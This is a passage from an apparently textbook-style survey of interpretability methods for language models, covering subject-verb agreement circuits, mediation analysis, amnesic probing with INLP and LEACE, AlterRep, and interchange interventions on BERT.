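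Something must keep the gates in that position until the verb. To find it, the researchers trained a linear model to predict from the activations of all units how deeply each word is embedded in the sentence's grammatical structure. Unit 1150, which had one of the highest weights, has a positive activation from the subject to the verb, even across a relative clause with its own verb, and its activation drops immediately afterwards. It has exceptionally strong positive connections to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 and exceptionally strong negative connections to their input gates, so its positive activation pushes both units towards keeping their values.

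The causal evidence for this last step is weaker than for the two number units. Lakretz and colleagues ablated the syntax-related units as a group, which reduced accuracy on most sentences with an intervening noun. The evidence for unit 1150's specific role comes from its activity and its connections.

Removing any single unit did not noticeably reduce accuracy on simple sentences, but units may still contribute to agreement there if several carry the same information. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten other units that encode the number of the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easier sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did. The LSTM therefore has two partly separate ways of producing agreement. One uses several units and works at short range, and the other depends on two units that preserve the subject's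 number across other nouns.

### Mediation analysis in three transformers

Zero may be an unusual value for a neuron, and ablation alone doesn't show what the neuron's other values mean. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) instead gave neurons the activations they would have if a singular subject were plural, or vice versa. They studied five sizes of GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet, and sampled 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures.

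Their measure y is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. For the two versions of the example,

y(singular) = p(are | The key to the cabinets) / p(is | The key to the cabinets)

y(plural) = p(is | The keys to the cabinets) / p(are | The keys to the cabinets).

The total effect (TE) is the proportional change in the measure when "keys" replaces "key". The verbs stay where they are in the fraction, so after the change the measure is

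p(are | The keys to the cabinets) / p(is | The keys to the cabinets) = 1 / y(plural).

Dividing by the starting value and subtracting 1 gives

TE = [1 / y(plural)] / y(singular) − 1 = 1 / [y(singular) × y(plural)] − 1.

If both values are 0.02, the right form is 50 times as probable as the wrong one in each sentence, and TE = 1/0.0004 − 1 = 2,499.

The formula is the same whichever sentence comes first, but a single value for both hides any difference between them. A model with y(singular) = 2 and y(plural) = 0.0002 would also have a TE of 2,499, even though it favours the wrong verb whenever the subject is singular. Finlayson and colleagues therefore also reported 1/y separately for singular and plural subjects. GPT-2 favoured the correct form more strongly for plural subjects in every structure. Lakretz and colleagues had seen a similar asymmetry in the LSTM, and suggested that English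 plural verbs are more frequent because they have the same form as the infinitive.

When subject and verb were adjacent, GPT-2's total effects ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 across model sizes, but larger models did not consistently have larger effects. An attractor between subject and verb reduced the effect, while one or two adverbs increased it. The number of intervening words cannot explain the difference, because "openly and deliberately" and "behind the cars" are both three words long. The researchers suspected that an adverb signals an upcoming verb. In a further analysis, adverbs raised the probability of both verb forms, as this explanation predicts.

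### The two layer patterns

Finlayson and colleagues then measured each neuron's natural indirect effect (NIE), the change in y when only that neuron takes its value from the other prompt. They averaged the effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer.

| Structure | Example | Effects across GPT-2's layers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses | Rise towards the last layers |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | Rise towards the last layers |
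| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | Peak at layer 0 and in the upper-middle layers, then fall to zero |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | Same as for one adverb |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | Same as for one adverb |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | Same as for one adverb |

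A single adverb was enough to change the pattern. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, while XLNet showed only one, which resembled GPT-2's pattern for separated subjects and verbs. Finlayson and colleagues describe "two distinct mechanisms" in GPT-2 and Transformer-XL in their summary, but in the body of the paper they write only that the patterns "may indicate" this. They conjecture that XLNet has a single mechanism because its training presents the words of a sentence in many different orders.

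The models' designs may explain part of the difference. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the vector at the last word of the prompt. In "The athlete", that word is the subject, so a neuron there can influence the verb even in the final layer. In "The key to the cabinets", an attention head has to carry the information that "key" is singular to "cabinets", and no attention heads follow the final layer. Vig and colleagues changed neurons at the profession word. If Finlayson and colleagues, who followed their approach, changed neurons at the subject, the effects in separated sentences had to reach zero in the final layer, whatever mechanism GPT-2 uses. XLNet predicts at the position of the missing word, never at the subject, which would explain why its effects approach zero in the final layer for every structure.

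Finlayson and colleagues also asked a more direct question, whether different structures involve the same neurons. They compared the top 5% of neurons in each layer between structures and checked whether the overlap matched a similarity score based on grammatical features, such as the presence of a relative clause. In GPT-2 Medium, structures with similar grammar shared more neurons, and the match was closest at layer 21 of 24. The researchers reported the best-matching layer for each model, which makes the agreement look stronger than it would for a typical layer. Structures shared fewer neurons in XLNet than in the other models. The researchers acknowledged that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that XLNet uses one mechanism for all structures.

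### Why attention heads gave unclear results

Attention heads must move the number of "key" to the position where the model predicts the verb, but Finlayson and colleagues could not find heads that clearly did so. In GPT-2 Small, most heads had positive effects in some structures and negative effects in others. The effects of all heads summed to nearly zero for most structures, and the researchers concluded that the effects might be noise. Setting heads to zero gave more consistent results but not a clearer explanation. For example, head 10 of layer 0 always had a strong effect, but it attends to the second word of the prompt in every sentence.

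One likely reason is that they replaced a head's attention weights, the mediator in Vig and colleagues' method. These weights determine which words the head takes information from. "Key" and "keys" are each the subject of their sentence, so a head that finds the subject should have nearly the same weights in both sentences. Exchanging the weights then changes almost nothing, even if the head carries the subject's number. The difference would be in the information the head takes from the subject.

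Later researchers found clear effects when they instead replaced a head's output, which includes that information. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) did this in five families of language models and 29 languages, prompting the models for the form of a named verb after a given pronoun. Each model tended to use heads in the same places for languages whose verbs change with the subject. English was closer to these languages in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending, than in its other forms.

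Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested a head by both ablation and replacement, using prompts such as "The key to the cabinet" in Pythia-1B, an openly available model with 16 layers. Their measure G is the average logarithm of the probability of the base input's correct verb divided by that of the other form. They defined

necessity = (G_base − G_ablated) / G_base

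sufficiency = (G_base − G_swapped) / (G_base − G_source).

To measure necessity, they set the component to its average activation. To measure sufficiency, they gave it the activation from the source input, whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. G was 3.48 for the base inputs and −3.48 for the source inputs. Ablating a single head, head 7 of layer 13, reduced G to 1.15, a necessity of (3.48 − 1.15)/3.48 = 67%. Giving that head its source activation changed G to −1.25, a sufficiency of (3.48 + 1.25)/6.96 = 68%.

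Different attention heads are responsible for subject–verb agreement at different points in training. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B already got 99.0% of the test pairs right, and two heads in layer 15 were mostly responsible. By step 18,000, head 7 of layer 13 had become the most important, though the model's behaviour had changed little.

### One mechanism or two

Later studies reproduce the two patterns across layers but don't establish that transformers have two separate mechanisms. Together, their results fit better with one largely shared mechanism, parts of which matter more when other words separate the subject and verb.

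*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) extended the mediation analysis to French, German, Dutch and Finnish. It examined the multilingual models XGLM and mBERT, along with monolingual BERT-type models, and again found one pattern for adjacent subjects and verbs and another for separated ones. BERT-type models make their prediction at the masked word, never at the subject, so the position of the subject cannot account for the whole difference between the patterns.

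They also found that different agreement structures in English share neurons. The overlap between each structure's 30 neurons with the largest effects was significantly greater than chance in both mBERT and XGLM. Almost none of these neurons were among the top 30 for common word pairs such as "coaxial cable", so they do not simply respond to words that often occur together. The overlap across languages was smaller. It was significant in XGLM but not for most pairs of structures in mBERT.

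Mueller and colleagues also found a difference between the structures when they replaced more and more neurons in XGLM, starting with the most important. For adjacent subjects and verbs, the effect peaked after they had replaced a minority of the neurons, then fell. For agreement across a singular relative clause, replacing almost every further group of neurons increased the effect. The researchers concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the model has two mechanisms or a single one whose output it uses differently depending on the sentence.

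Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, studied 67 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. In seven models, they selected the 1% of units whose activations differed most reliably between the two sentences of a pair. Different tests of subject–verb agreement shared 40.3% of these units on average. The units for subject–verb, determiner–noun ("these keys") and pronoun agreement overlapped by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% for agreement and other phenomena.

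This supports some sharing, but the study did not compare adjacent with separated subjects and verbs. It also selected units by a method closer to probing than to intervention, and the researchers describe their analyses as primarily correlational. Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units, but the drop ranged from 0.8% in DeepSeek's model to 20.9% in Google's Gemma. As a control, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs so that only the meaning of a sentence changed. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, not far below the lowest overlap between two types of agreement.

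The best evidence for a component that matters only at a distance comes from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026), which studied the link between a word such as "who" and the gap it leaves later in the sentence, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked". Three attention heads in Pythia-1B contributed to this link across seven constructions. Kumon and Yanaka then scaled these heads' activations by different factors and tested the model on BLiMP. Strengthening the heads also improved subject–verb agreement, but only where a prepositional phrase or relative clause came before the verb. They suggested that the heads help with grammatical structure in general. The result fits a separate mechanism for long-distance agreement, but it would also arise if the model had little room to improve on simpler sentences. None of the three heads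 is the one that Yao and colleagues found to carry number in the same model.

Yao and colleagues provide the most direct test. Using sentences with a prepositional phrase, they reduced the mechanism to 18 neurons and head 7 of layer 13. Ten of the neurons are at the subject, in layers before the head, and eight are at the prediction position, in layers after it. They then tested this circuit on other kinds of sentences.

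| Sentence type | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Across a prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
| Across a subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Across an object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

A circuit found on sentences with separated subjects and verbs accounted for most of the agreement both in those sentences and in ones with adjacent subjects and verbs, which is evidence against a separate mechanism for the adjacent case. This evidence comes from one model and only 32 pairs of simple sentences, and the researchers chose some of the neurons by hand. They also found signs of a difference, since activations from simple sentences had only weak effects when inserted into other structures. But the circuit worked across phrases and whole clauses and failed on sentences with an added adverb,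 so its limits don't match the division into adjacent and separated cases.

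## Amnesic probing and the removal of a property

Ablation can show that a neuron or an attention head matters, but a property such as part of speech may extend over hundreds of neurons. Amnesic probing removes the property and leaves the neurons in place. Elazar and colleagues reason that if a model uses a property to predict words, removing it should make the predictions worse. If the predictions stay the same, the property probably contributes little to them. The method needs labelled words, but no matched prompts like those with "nurse" and "man". Such pairs are hard to construct for part of speech, because replacing a noun with a verb changes much else in a sentence.

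### Iterative nullspace projection

To erase a property, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), mainly to keep gender and other sensitive attributes out of automatic decisions. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activation vectors. Its weights form a matrix W with one row per label.
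2. Find the nullspace of W, which contains every vector x for which Wx = 0. The classifier cannot tell these vectors apart, because it gives them all the same scores.
3. Project each activation vector onto the nullspace, which means replacing it with the nearest vector there.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat.

Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new classifier scored within one percentage point of the majority rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

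For a property with two labels, one row of weights w is enough. If w has length 1, the projection is

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

Take an invented example in two dimensions. A singular noun has the vector (0.5, 1), a plural noun has (0.5, −1), and the probe has learned w = (0.6, 0.8). The nouns score 1.1 and −0.5, so the sign of the score separates them. Projection gives

(0.5, 1) − 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.16, 0.12)

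(0.5, −1) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

Both nouns now score zero on this probe. They still lie at different points on a line, so a second probe can separate them. A second projection moves both to (0, 0) and destroys everything else the vectors contained. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, far more than the two here, but every round removes some of them.

### Two controls

Almost any change to a network's activations will harm its predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If that did as much damage as removing the property, they concluded they had no evidence that the model used the property.

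Their second control restores the property. They attached a 32-number code for the correct label to each erased vector and trained the final prediction step to use it, with the rest of BERT frozen. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain why it fell. The researchers acknowledge, however, that INLP may still have removed other information and that the extra training may have compensated for the loss.

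### What BERT lost

In the first experiment, BERT received the complete sentence, including the word it had to predict, and predicted about 94% of words correctly. The researchers erased each property from the last layer. A dependency label gives a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Majority rate | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal | After giving the property back |
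|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Erasing coarse part of speech, which distinguishes nouns, verbs and ten other classes, lowered the model's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Erasing phrase ends did not lower the model's accuracy, although a probe could predict them with 83.1% accuracy.

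BERT's errors also suggest that it had lost part-of-speech information in particular. In a second experiment, BERT had to infer masked words from context. The erasure reduced its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6% and on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. After the erasure, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and" and "final" in place of "a". For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards.

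The lack of correlation between probe accuracy and importance (p = 0.87) depends on Elazar and colleagues' use of raw accuracy. The named-entity probe scored highest but beat the majority rate by only 7 points. Ranking the probes by their lead over the majority rate gives a correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word prediction, though this too is based on only six properties. The properties also fall in the same order by loss as by number of directions removed, and Elazar and colleagues advise against comparing the importance of properties for this reason.

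Phrase boundaries are a clear counterexample to the idea that a model uses any property a probe can detect. Probes identified them about 25 points more accurately than always guessing the most common label, yet erasing them from the last layer did not reduce BERT's accuracy. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When words were masked, erasing the boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers.

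### Dependency labels

The result for dependency labels is the weakest. INLP removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors to erase them, and accuracy was so low after both erasure (7.1%) and the removal of random directions (12.3%) that the gap means little. Giving the labels back restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so INLP had also removed much other information.

With masked words, BERT's accuracy before any removal was 57.0%. INLP removed 820 directions, more than the vectors have dimensions, so some must have overlapped. Erasure and random removal both left an accuracy of 4.67%, and giving the labels back raised it only to 20.5%. This experiment therefore provides no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores them either, because random removal alone eliminated almost all of the accuracy.

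### Mean projection and LEACE

INLP removes so much partly because each step removes whatever direction a new classifier happens to learn. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed mean projection instead. For two labels, it removes the direction between the two groups' average vectors. In the example above, the singular and plural vectors differ only in their second coordinate, so both become (0.5, 0). One projection erases grammatical number and preserves the first coordinate, which INLP would have destroyed.

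Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the vectors for each label have the same average. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear classifier's average output for a label equals its output for that label's average vector. With the usual convex measures of error, variation around that average output cannot reduce the expected error. So if all labels have the same average vector, the classifier can do no better than a constant output.

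Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance, among all transformations made of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift:

r(x) = x − S⁺PS(x − μ).

μ is the average of all vectors. S rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the labels, and S⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts this part from x. For a set of 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360.

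Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the original experiment with all three methods. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy, in per cent, for words that were not masked. Each "random" column shows the accuracy after removing as many random directions as the preceding method removed.

| Property | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
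|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property in two of three cases. One of those cases, fine-grained part of speech, had passed this control in the original study. INLP now needed to remove 765 directions instead of 585, which the researchers attribute to randomness in training its classifiers. Mean projection and LEACE passed the control in all three cases, and restoring the property raised accuracy above 96%.

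The new results support the original claim that all three properties matter to BERT's predictions, but the effects are much smaller. Erasing dependency labels lowers BERT's accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points instead of 87, and erasing coarse part of speech lowers it by 4 to 7 instead of 32. Fine part of speech now has the largest effect. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs and could not obtain the data for the other three properties.

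The choice of method can also affect where a property seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

### Information that linear erasure leaves behind

All three methods remove only what a linear classifier can detect. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of INLP to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A probe with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

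BERT's later layers can use such remnants. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, using unmasked text, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. A loss of accuracy can therefore be evidence that a model uses a property, but it is only weak evidence against use if accuracy doesn't fall. The problem is smaller when researchers erase a property from the last layer, because only a linear step separates that layer from the scores for each word.

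Removing nonlinear information as well is much harder. Belrose and colleagues note that erasure designed for one type of nonlinear classifier tends to fail against others. They conjecture that no general method can remove nonlinear information without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore tests representations with nonlinear classifiers after applying LEACE.

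### Correlated properties

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, raised the more serious objection that amnesic probing can indicate that a model uses a property when it does not. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the first number encodes a person's profession and the second their gender. The vectors (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) then represent two people with the same profession. A gender probe needs only the second number, but w = (0.6, 0.8) also gives weight to the first. After one round of INLP, the profession values become −0.16 and 0.8. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first number ignored gender before the erasure, but now assigns the two people different professions.

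Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can learn such weights even when the second number alone would give perfect accuracy. Their proof covers classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If profession also separates those nearest examples by gender, giving profession some weight widens the margin.

They tested the consequences with classifiers that could not have learned to use the property. One classifier was trained to detect whether two sentences contradict each other. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "nobody" or "never", so the researchers trained it only on examples in which the presence of these words never varied. INLP should then have had no effect. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. A researcher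 using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

The random control would probably not reveal this mistake, since a few random directions are unlikely to include the ones the task depends on. Restoring the property is a better check, because a label for negation cannot fully replace lost information about contradiction. This check works less well the more strongly negation and contradiction correlate.

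LEACE avoids the slanted probe, but it still alters properties that correlate with the one it erases. If people of different genders have different professions on average, a linear classifier can partly predict gender from profession, so complete linear erasure of gender must also change the profession values. In language, part of speech correlates with word position, word frequency and many other properties.

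Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, dealt with correlated properties by naming them in advance. They trained BERT further to remove one concept, such as the adjectives in a text, from its representations while preserving chosen control concepts. They then compared a classifier's predictions with and without this training, and checked the estimated effects against pairs of texts that differed only in the concept. The method requires researchers to know which other concepts matter. It also produces a second model, and Elazar and colleagues decided against such training because they wanted to explain the original one. Kumar and colleagues found that training a network against a probe often failed to remove a concept completely.

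### States the model never produces

Another objection is that the later layers may fail simply because a vector with the property erased is unlike the vectors they normally receive. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured how much each method changed the direction of BERT's vectors, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction stays the same. For dependency labels, the similarity after INLP was only 0.31. Across the three properties, it was 0.80 to 0.91 after mean projection and 0.89 to 0.95 after LEACE.

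A smaller change weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. LEACE still moves the average representations of nouns, verbs and determiners to the same point, even though every real word has a part of speech.

Another experiment by Belrose and colleagues suggests the problem is real. They used LEACE to erase part of speech at every layer of seven language models and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text. In Pythia-12B, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 0.63 after random removal. A predictor that ignores context and uses only the frequency of each word would score 2.66. Losing part of speech should not make a model worse than that, so the erasure probably disrupted other processing too. The three LLaMA models stayed well below their word-frequency baseline of 2.90, with errors of 1.73 to 1.96.

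### Flipping a property instead of deleting it

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced AlterRep, which gives a property the opposite value. It starts from the directions w₁, …, wₘ that INLP finds and splits a vector into two parts:

h = n + Σ (wᵢ · h)wᵢ.

Here n is the projection onto the nullspace and the sum is the part that carries the property. Amnesic probing keeps only n. AlterRep builds two new vectors,

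h⁺ = n + α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

h⁻ = n − α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ,

where α sets the strength of the change. Every probe classifies h⁺ as having the property and h⁻ as lacking it. With α = 1, the singular noun (0.5, 1) from the earlier example becomes (−0.82, −0.76), and its score changes from 1.1 to −1.1.

The researchers used AlterRep to test how BERT handles relative clauses. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" stands outside the clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT represented the verb as inside the clause, it should favour "are", which agrees with "officers". The researchers found eight directions that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. To find these directions, they used only sentences with past-tense verbs, so that the directions would be unlikely to encode grammatical number.

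Marking the hidden verb as inside the clause at layer 7 of 12 raised the probability of the wrong verb form by 14 percentage points. Marking it as outside lowered that probability by at most 2 points, though it started at only 8%. In sentences where BERT had favoured the wrong form, the same change lowered it by up to 16 points. Probes could detect clause boundaries in every layer, but only changes to the middle layers affected the verb in the predicted way.

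AlterRep tests a more specific prediction than amnesic probing does, so general damage is a less likely explanation for its results. Errors increased where the two nouns differed in number, but not significantly where they matched or where there was no relative clause. Flipping random directions did not produce this pattern. The new vectors may still be unnatural, particularly since the experiments used α = 4, which quadruples the part carrying the property. Erasure and flipping are closely related. In *MidSteer* (2026), erasure reduces the covariance between vectors and labels to zero, while flipping reverses its sign.

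### Erasing a property and inserting an activation

Researchers can also change a property's value by inserting an activation from another input, such as replacing the activation at "key" with the one at "keys". The new value then comes from the model instead of a classifier. This requires no labels or probe directions, and the copied activation includes any nonlinear information about the property. The activation also carries everything else that differs between the two inputs, so researchers must choose inputs that differ only in that property.

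Erasure is useful for a property that no simple change of wording can isolate, and the same set of directions can be removed across thousands of sentences. But it tests only whether the model will do worse. Copying the activation from "keys" tests a more specific prediction, that the model will replace "is" with "are". Interchange interventions compare the model's outputs after such copying with those of a hypothesised algorithm.

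## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention, or swap, copies an activation from the network's run on a source input into its run on a base input. Mediation analysis does this too, but in an interchange intervention the researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might be following and uses it to predict the output after the swap. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the method in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* to study how BERT handles negation. A year later, Geiger and colleagues gave it a formal basis in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what happens inside a network.

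### Predicting the exact output

Take again the hypothesis that a network adds three digits x, y and z by first computing S = x + y and then adding z. Geiger and colleagues test it with (1, 2, 3) as the base input, for which the output is 6, and (4, 5, 6) as the source input. A location that stores S holds 3 during the base run and 9 during the source run, so copying the 9 into the base run should change the output to

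4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

The algorithm gives the same answer if S is 9 and z is still 3. Any other output counts against the hypothesis that this location stores S.

The adding network described earlier fails this test, but another appendix to the same paper describes one that passes. Its output is a weighted sum of three hidden neurons, two of which hold x + y.

| Hidden neuron | Holds | Base value | Source value | Weight to the output | Output after the swap |
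|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | x + y | 3 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| Second | z | 3 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Third | x + y | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

As before, a probe could read x + y from the third neuron even though its weight is zero.

One swap is not enough to confirm the hypothesis. Each source digit in this example is 3 larger than the corresponding base digit, so a location that stored x + z or y + z would also produce 12. With (1, 2, 4) as the base and (5, 3, 6) as the source, the output would be 12 if the location stores x + y, 13 if it stores x + z, and 10 if it stores y + z. The hypothesis predicts an output for every ordered pair of inputs, and three digits allow 1,000 inputs and therefore a million pairs.

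Exact predictions can also separate components that look equally important. In another of the paper's examples, a network adds four digits. One neuron holds the sum of the first two, and another the sum of the last two. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both neurons hold 7. Integrated gradients, a common method for dividing an output among the components that contributed to it, assigns 7 to each. With (1, 1, 9, 9) as the source input, swapping the first neuron's value gives 2 + 7 = 9, and swapping the second's gives 7 + 18 = 25. These results show which digits each neuron adds.

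### Constructive abstraction

The relation that these swaps test for is constructive abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in 2019. It requires a way to divide the network's neurons into separate groups, one for each variable in the algorithm, with any remaining neurons left out. A translation τ converts the activations of each group into a value of the matching variable. This also determines which interventions on the network correspond to which interventions on the algorithm. If ω(i) is the counterpart of an intervention i, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network when

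τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart. The translation must also cover every value and every permitted intervention in the algorithm.

In the small addition network, let i set the first neuron to 9 while the input is (1, 2, 3). The second neuron holds 3 and the output is 12. τ translates this state into S = 9, z = 3 and a total of 12. Setting S to 9 in the algorithm gives the same three values. So intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

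The algorithm can have far fewer connections than the network it describes, even if every neuron in the network connects to every neuron in the next layer. In the algorithm, S does not depend on z, but the neurons that store S may receive input from z and even correlate with it. The abstraction still holds if the information they carry about z does not affect the output.

Geiger and colleagues divide the work into three stages:

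1. **Hypothesis.** Write down an algorithm with explicit intermediate variables, such as S.
2. **Alignment search.** Match each variable to a location in the network. Here "alignment" means only this matching and has nothing to do with aligning AI with human aims.
3. **Interchange test.** Copy activations at that location from source runs into base runs, and compare each output with the algorithm's.

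If every swap for every pair of inputs gives the predicted output, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network on those inputs. Neither of the trained BERT models in the two studies met this standard, so the researchers needed a way to measure partial success.

### Entailment and negation

The 2020 study used natural language inference, the same task as in Ravichander and colleagues' probing experiments. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", because flowers are plants. Without "not", the second sentence entails the first. Geiger, Richardson and Potts built Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a dataset of such cases, by replacing a noun in an existing sentence with a more general or more specific one. Half of its 2,678 examples are entailments, and 1,202 contain "not".

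They first tested a BERT model trained on SNLI, a standard inference dataset. It got 94.4% of the examples without negation right, but only 2.2% of those with negation. Guessing would yield 50%, so BERT was evidently treating the negated sentences as if "not" were absent. It had little chance to learn negation from SNLI, where only 38 examples have negation in both sentences. But adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, to the training data hardly changed the result.

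The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on some of the negated examples and tested it on others, whose replaced words, such as "dog" and "building", had not appeared in the negated training examples. BERT got 90.0% of these right, and its accuracy on SNLI barely changed (from 90.8% to 90.5%). The earlier 2.2% was for all the negated examples, not just the held-out ones, but the improvement is far too large for this difference to explain.

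Correct answers alone do not reveal how BERT arrives at them. A much simpler model that ignores word order reached 95.5% on the same test, although its SNLI accuracy fell from 78.9% to 65.9%. The researchers themselves considered the test scores weak evidence about BERT's internal workings. They wanted to know whether BERT follows an algorithm they called INFER:

1. Find the relation between the two exchanged words and store it in a variable, *lexrel*. The relation is "forward" if the first word is more specific than the second, as with "pugs" and "dogs", and "reverse" if it is more general, as with "trees" and "elms".
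2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the relation.
3. Answer "entailment" if the result is forward and "neutral" if it is reverse.

The algorithm predicts the result of every swap. Copying the source input's value of *lexrel* into the base should flip the answer if the two values differ and leave it unchanged if they match. For example, let the base input be a negated pair of sentences in which "elms" replaces "trees". The relation is reverse, "not" turns it into forward, and the answer is "entailment". The source input has "pugs" in the first sentence and "dogs" in the second, so its relation is forward. When this value replaces the base's, "not" turns it into reverse and the answer should become "neutral". If BERT implements the algorithm, copying the corresponding activation from the pair about dogs to the pair about trees should change its answer in the same way.

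### Seven million swaps at one location

The researchers considered only the vectors at the two exchanged words and at a marker that begins the input, giving 3 × 12 = 36 candidate locations across BERT's 12 layers. Probes could decode *lexrel* accurately and selectively at 34 of them.

Testing every pair of examples at every location would have taken more than 250 million swaps. The researchers therefore tried a random sample of swaps at each location and chose the most promising location, the exchanged word in the second sentence at layer 3. They then ran all 2,678 × 2,678 swaps there, about 7 million.

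They then looked for sets of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. They treated each example as a point in a graph and linked two points if the swaps between them succeeded, so each such set was a clique, a group of points that are all linked to each other. Finding the largest clique in a big graph is computationally very hard, so they used a procedure that repeatedly discards the least connected example. It found four separate sets, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

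A set of 98 examples is a demanding result because all 98 × 97 = 9,506 swaps between different examples must succeed. But the set makes up only 3.7% of MoNLI, and the four sets together make up 9.1%.

The researchers calculated that if swaps produced random answers, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. This rules out chance, but swaps at a location that doesn't store *lexrel* need not produce random answers. If the location had no influence, BERT would always keep its original answer, which is what INFER predicts whenever the two relations match. All examples with the same relation would then form one large consistent set. To exclude this, the researchers accepted only sets that contained both relations, and in each of the four sets, many swaps changed BERT's answer.

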